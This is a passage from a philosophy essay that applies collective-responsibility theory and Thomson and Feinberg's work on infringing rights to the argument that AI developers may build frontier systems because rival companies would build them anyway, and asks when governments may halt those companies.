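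The surgeons escape individual blame only because each would have stayed away whatever the other did. If Patch would have come in had Slice been ready to operate, Slice could have saved the patient and did wrong by playing golf. Baum makes this point about two factory owners who pollute a river. It also applies to any AI company whose rivals would stop if it did, so a wrong can belong to the group alone only if every company would have carried on whatever the others did.

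Jackson also argued that a group's right action can include an action that would be wrong for one member to take. Suppose two drivers approach a crossroads, and one has the right of way. Together they would act rightly if the other driver gave way and she drove on. But he isn't going to give way, so she ought to brake. Similarly, the AI companies might act rightly together by all stopping, though one of them would achieve nothing, or do harm, by stopping alone. A developer can therefore accept Jackson's view, agree that the industry is doing wrong, and keep building. An outsider can do little to prevent the wrong by influencing only that developer, but can prevent it by influencing all the companies.

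Dietz locates the serious wrong in what Parfit's two killers do together, rather than in what each does as a killer. He compares them with a doctor who has two dying patients and a drug that would kill them painlessly at the very moment their disease would have. The drug would make their organs safe to transplant and so save a third person, but the patients refuse it. Dietz thinks it at least debatable whether the doctor should give it to them anyway, so killings that shorten nobody's life seem to him less serious than ordinary ones. Because Parfit's killers shorten the man's life only together, treating the shooting as two separate killings doesn't account for how bad it is.

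The example is less convincing to anyone who accepts that people can wrong us without leaving us worse off. On that view, the doctor gravely wrongs both patients by overriding their refusal, and each killer gravely wrongs the man they shoot, so we don't need to appeal to the group to explain the wrong.

### Who has the duty to stop

One objection to Jackson's view is that nobody seems to have committed the wrong. Baum holds that right and wrong apply primarily to what individual agents can do, and says that Jackson at least needs to argue for departing from this.

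Stephanie Collins reaches a similar result in *Group Duties* (2019). She calls a group a collective if it has a shared procedure for making decisions, as a state, a company or a few friends planning a trip do. A coalition shares a goal but has no such procedure, and a combination has neither. She argues that only collectives can have duties. To fulfil a duty, rather than merely happen to do what it requires, an agent has to act for the right reasons. She thinks this takes a decision, which a group without a procedure can't make. In later work, Collins allows that looser groups have abilities but still denies that they have obligations, because obligations are meant to guide action.

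Competing AI companies share no decision procedure, so by this account they have no duty as a group to stop. Collins would take "they ought to stop" to mean that each company should take steps towards a joint halt. A company that has made no effort would therefore be doing wrong individually. If all of them had made every reasonable effort and failed, she would find no wrong, but Jackson still might.

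Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, objects with a story about strangers on a beach. A swimmer is in trouble, and one of the strangers starts out towards her despite the current. Others follow, each watching the people nearby, until they form a human chain and can pull her in. They never commit to a procedure, but they respond to the swimmer's need and to their own ability to help. Björnsson doubts that a formal procedure would make them better able to do this, since some parliaments take years to reach a decision. He also points out that if statements about a group's duty are true whenever its members have the right individual duties, it is hard to deny that the group has a duty in that sense.

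His case seems strong for small groups who can see what is needed. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* takes a position between the two, which fits AI fairly well. It argues that people in an unstructured group can hold a duty together if they are capable of acting jointly, but that it isn't plausible to give all humans a joint duty to deal with climate change or poverty. Three or four leading labs whose chiefs already exchange proposals are much more like the strangers on the beach than like all of humanity. That comparison is harder to make for dozens of projects in as many countries.

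Outsiders can act before philosophers settle this. In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) prefers building better groups to attributing obligations to uncoordinated ones, so that a framework is in place when people need to act together. A donor could do this by funding a body through which labs make joint commitments and check one another's compliance. If the labs committed themselves to the body's procedure, they would become a collective, and even Collins would agree that they could then have duties as a group.

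### The hiker and the cabin

A developer may be justified in building frontier AI and still owe something to the people this endangers. The standard example comes from Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a locked, empty cabin. He breaks a window, shelters for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. He would have died otherwise. Nearly everyone agrees that he was justified, but also that he must pay for the damage.

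Feinberg thinks the hiker's duty to pay shows that the owner still had his rights during the storm. If the hiker had infringed no right, he might give the owner some money out of kindness, but he could hardly owe him compensation.

In *Self-Defense and Rights*, Thomson (1977) distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. We infringe a person's right when we do something they have a right that we not do. We violate it only if we also act wrongly. The hiker infringed the owner's rights without violating them. In Thomson's example, a child will die without protein, and the only way to get some in time is to break into an absent neighbour's freezer and take a steak. She thinks we may do this, but must then pay for the steak and repair the freezer.

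Some philosophers, known as specificationists, reply that the owner had no right against the hiker. They say the full statement of a property right includes an exception for people who will otherwise die. Thomson considers two ways to write such exceptions. If people have a right only against *wrongful* break-ins, we can't use the right to explain why a particular break-in is or isn't wrongful. If we list the exceptions one by one, the list has no obvious end, and nobody could know what rights they have until they had settled every hard case. Neither method explains why the hiker should pay the owner.

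Who should pay for the harm is also disputed. In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, Spafford (2025) rejects the view that a person who infringes a right always has a special duty to cover the loss. In his example, a computer glitch sends someone an email from another person's account giving permission for an act. The recipient has no reason to doubt the email, goes ahead, and causes a costly loss. It seems unfair to make the recipient bear the whole cost. A developer that relied on careful but mistaken evidence about its rivals could make a similar complaint, though the complaint is weaker if the company profits from the risk it imposes.

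A developer that builds because of the danger from its rivals is like the hiker who broke into a cabin to escape a storm, but its position is worse in some ways. The hiker damaged a few replaceable things, whereas the developer risks everybody else's lives. Nobody could pay or receive compensation after an extinction, so the developer would have to pay in advance. Even $1,000 for each of the eight billion people exposed would come to $8 trillion, and few of them would accept so little for a one-in-ten chance of death.

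The trolley case is more favourable to the developer. Thomson thinks that a driver who turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one owes no compensation to the heirs of the worker killed. She thinks I do owe compensation if I kill someone who innocently threatens my life, since I take that person's life to save my own. A developer would resemble the driver if it only redirected an existing danger, but one that creates a second danger to hold off the first, and earns money from doing so, seems to me closer to the person who breaks into the cabin.

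Outsiders shouldn't treat a justified infringement as they would a crime. The owner's neighbour would do something terrible if he threw the hiker back into the snow. But he could tell the hiker to burn the chairs before the piano, to leave when the storm ends, and to pay for what he has used. A mountain club could build a public shelter so the next hiker doesn't need to break in. Outsiders to AI development could likewise demand precautions and payment while the danger from rivals lasts, and work to end that danger so nobody has to build in response to it.

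### A danger with no wrongdoer

Suppose a government accepts none of this and concludes that the companies do no wrong, individually or together, and infringe nobody's rights. It could still have reason to act if their systems carried, say, a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone. Governments would try to deflect an asteroid with the same chance of destroying humanity, even though an asteroid can't do wrong.

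Companies are easier to stop than an asteroid, because they respond to laws, taxes and arguments. But their owners and staff have rights, so a government needs a better reason to interfere with them than to deflect an asteroid. In an example from Thomson, a man with schizophrenia hallucinates that an enemy tank is heading for his family, and drives his own tank at a stranger to stop it. The stranger may fire on him, even though he is not to blame. By the same reasoning, a government could close a blameless company to protect the public. It might then owe the owners and staff compensation, as Thomson thinks we do when we kill an innocent threat to save ourselves, but the compensation would be small compared with the benefit of removing a one-in-ten risk of extinction.

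The man in the tank is blameless but not justified. Philosophers disagree about whether civilians may shoot down a pilot who is justified in bombing a factory beside their homes. If civilians may not shoot him down, a developer with a real justification might have a stronger claim against interference than the man in the tank.

An outsider who cares only about the size of the danger also has no reason to stop a developer that is reducing it. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of forest so that a larger fire can't cross it. This smaller fire burns like any other, but a town that put it out and left the larger one alone would be worse off.

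### One company or all of them

"Others would build it" can be true if any one AI company stops, but false if a government stops them all. Similarly, a town with three bakers may have plenty of bread if any one of them closes, but not if all three do. If a law stopped every developer capable of building frontier AI, none of them could use this defence.

The defence does count against stopping one company alone. If the equal-replacement version is right, closing one company is pointless because a substitute would bring the same risks and benefits. If the safer-developer version is right, closing the careful company makes the world more dangerous. In the earlier displacement example, where a slightly worse rival is 95% likely to step in, closing only the careful company raises the total risk from 10% to 11.4%.

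A citizen who boycotts one company, or a donor who pays for a campaign against it, has to take this seriously. A government has more options, but it may not manage to stop everyone. Suppose that stopping both labs would leave a 2% risk from others, and that if the attempt fails, the careful lab obeys the law and the rival doesn't. If s is the chance of success, attempting a general halt reduces the risk when:

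s × 2% + (1 − s) × 11.4% < 10%

This holds if s is above about 15%. The same threshold applies to a campaign that closes the careful lab first, hoping this will lead to a general halt, if a halt had no chance otherwise. If the rival is no worse than the careful lab and certain to replace it, a failed attempt leaves the risk at 10%, so any chance of success reduces the risk. These calculations leave out the benefits that a halt would delay and the cost of enforcing it.

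National governments are in between, because the United States can stop American companies but not Chinese ones. A government could therefore use the same defence about other countries, but it would need new evidence about how fast foreign labs could advance without American ones to follow. If the evidence supported the defence, the United States would have a reason to seek an agreement with China before or while stopping its own companies. Similarly, many people oppose giving up their country's nuclear weapons alone but would welcome a treaty under which every country gave them up, and these views are consistent.

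What is left to prevent depends on which version the developer uses and whether it succeeds:

| | **The defence succeeds** | **The defence fails** |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal-replacement version** | This developer wrongs nobody. The developers may still do wrong as a group. | The developer wrongs the people it endangers, even if a substitute would have done the same. |
| **Safer-developer version** | This developer acts permissibly but may infringe people's rights and owe them something. A worse developer would do wrong by building. | The developer wrongs the people it endangers, though an honest mistake about its rivals may excuse it. |

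The danger remains in all four cases. A developer whose defence fails might also have some other justification, which the table leaves out.

### The case that nothing wrongful remains

A defender can try to show that no wrong remains, even though the danger does. Imagine three equally dangerous companies, each certain that the others will continue. All three have worked honestly for a joint halt and failed. Because they are equally dangerous, there is no worst developer to blame. They share no decision procedure, so they don't form a group agent that could do wrong. The defender can add that people's rights contain an exception for cases like this one, and that if the hiker has to pay the cabin's owner, it is because he benefited from the cabin, not because he infringed a right.

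This position is coherent, and it matters to anyone who thinks a state may use force only to stop people from wronging one another. Such a state could deflect the asteroid, which has no rights, but would have to leave the three companies alone.

The position holds only if several disputed claims are all true. It depends on either the principle that an act wrongs nobody unless it leaves someone worse off, or an exception to people's right not to be killed. The principle implies that Ames barely wronged Clara, because Bell was about to shoot her anyway. The exception is open to Thomson's objection that a defender must show that building is permissible before claiming the exception, and so can't use the exception to show it.

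Hardly any state limits its use of force in this way either. A traveller who catches a deadly infectious disease has done nothing wrong, but most people accept that a government may quarantine him, and many think it should also pay for his room and lost wages. By the same reasoning, a government would be allowed to stop three blameless companies.
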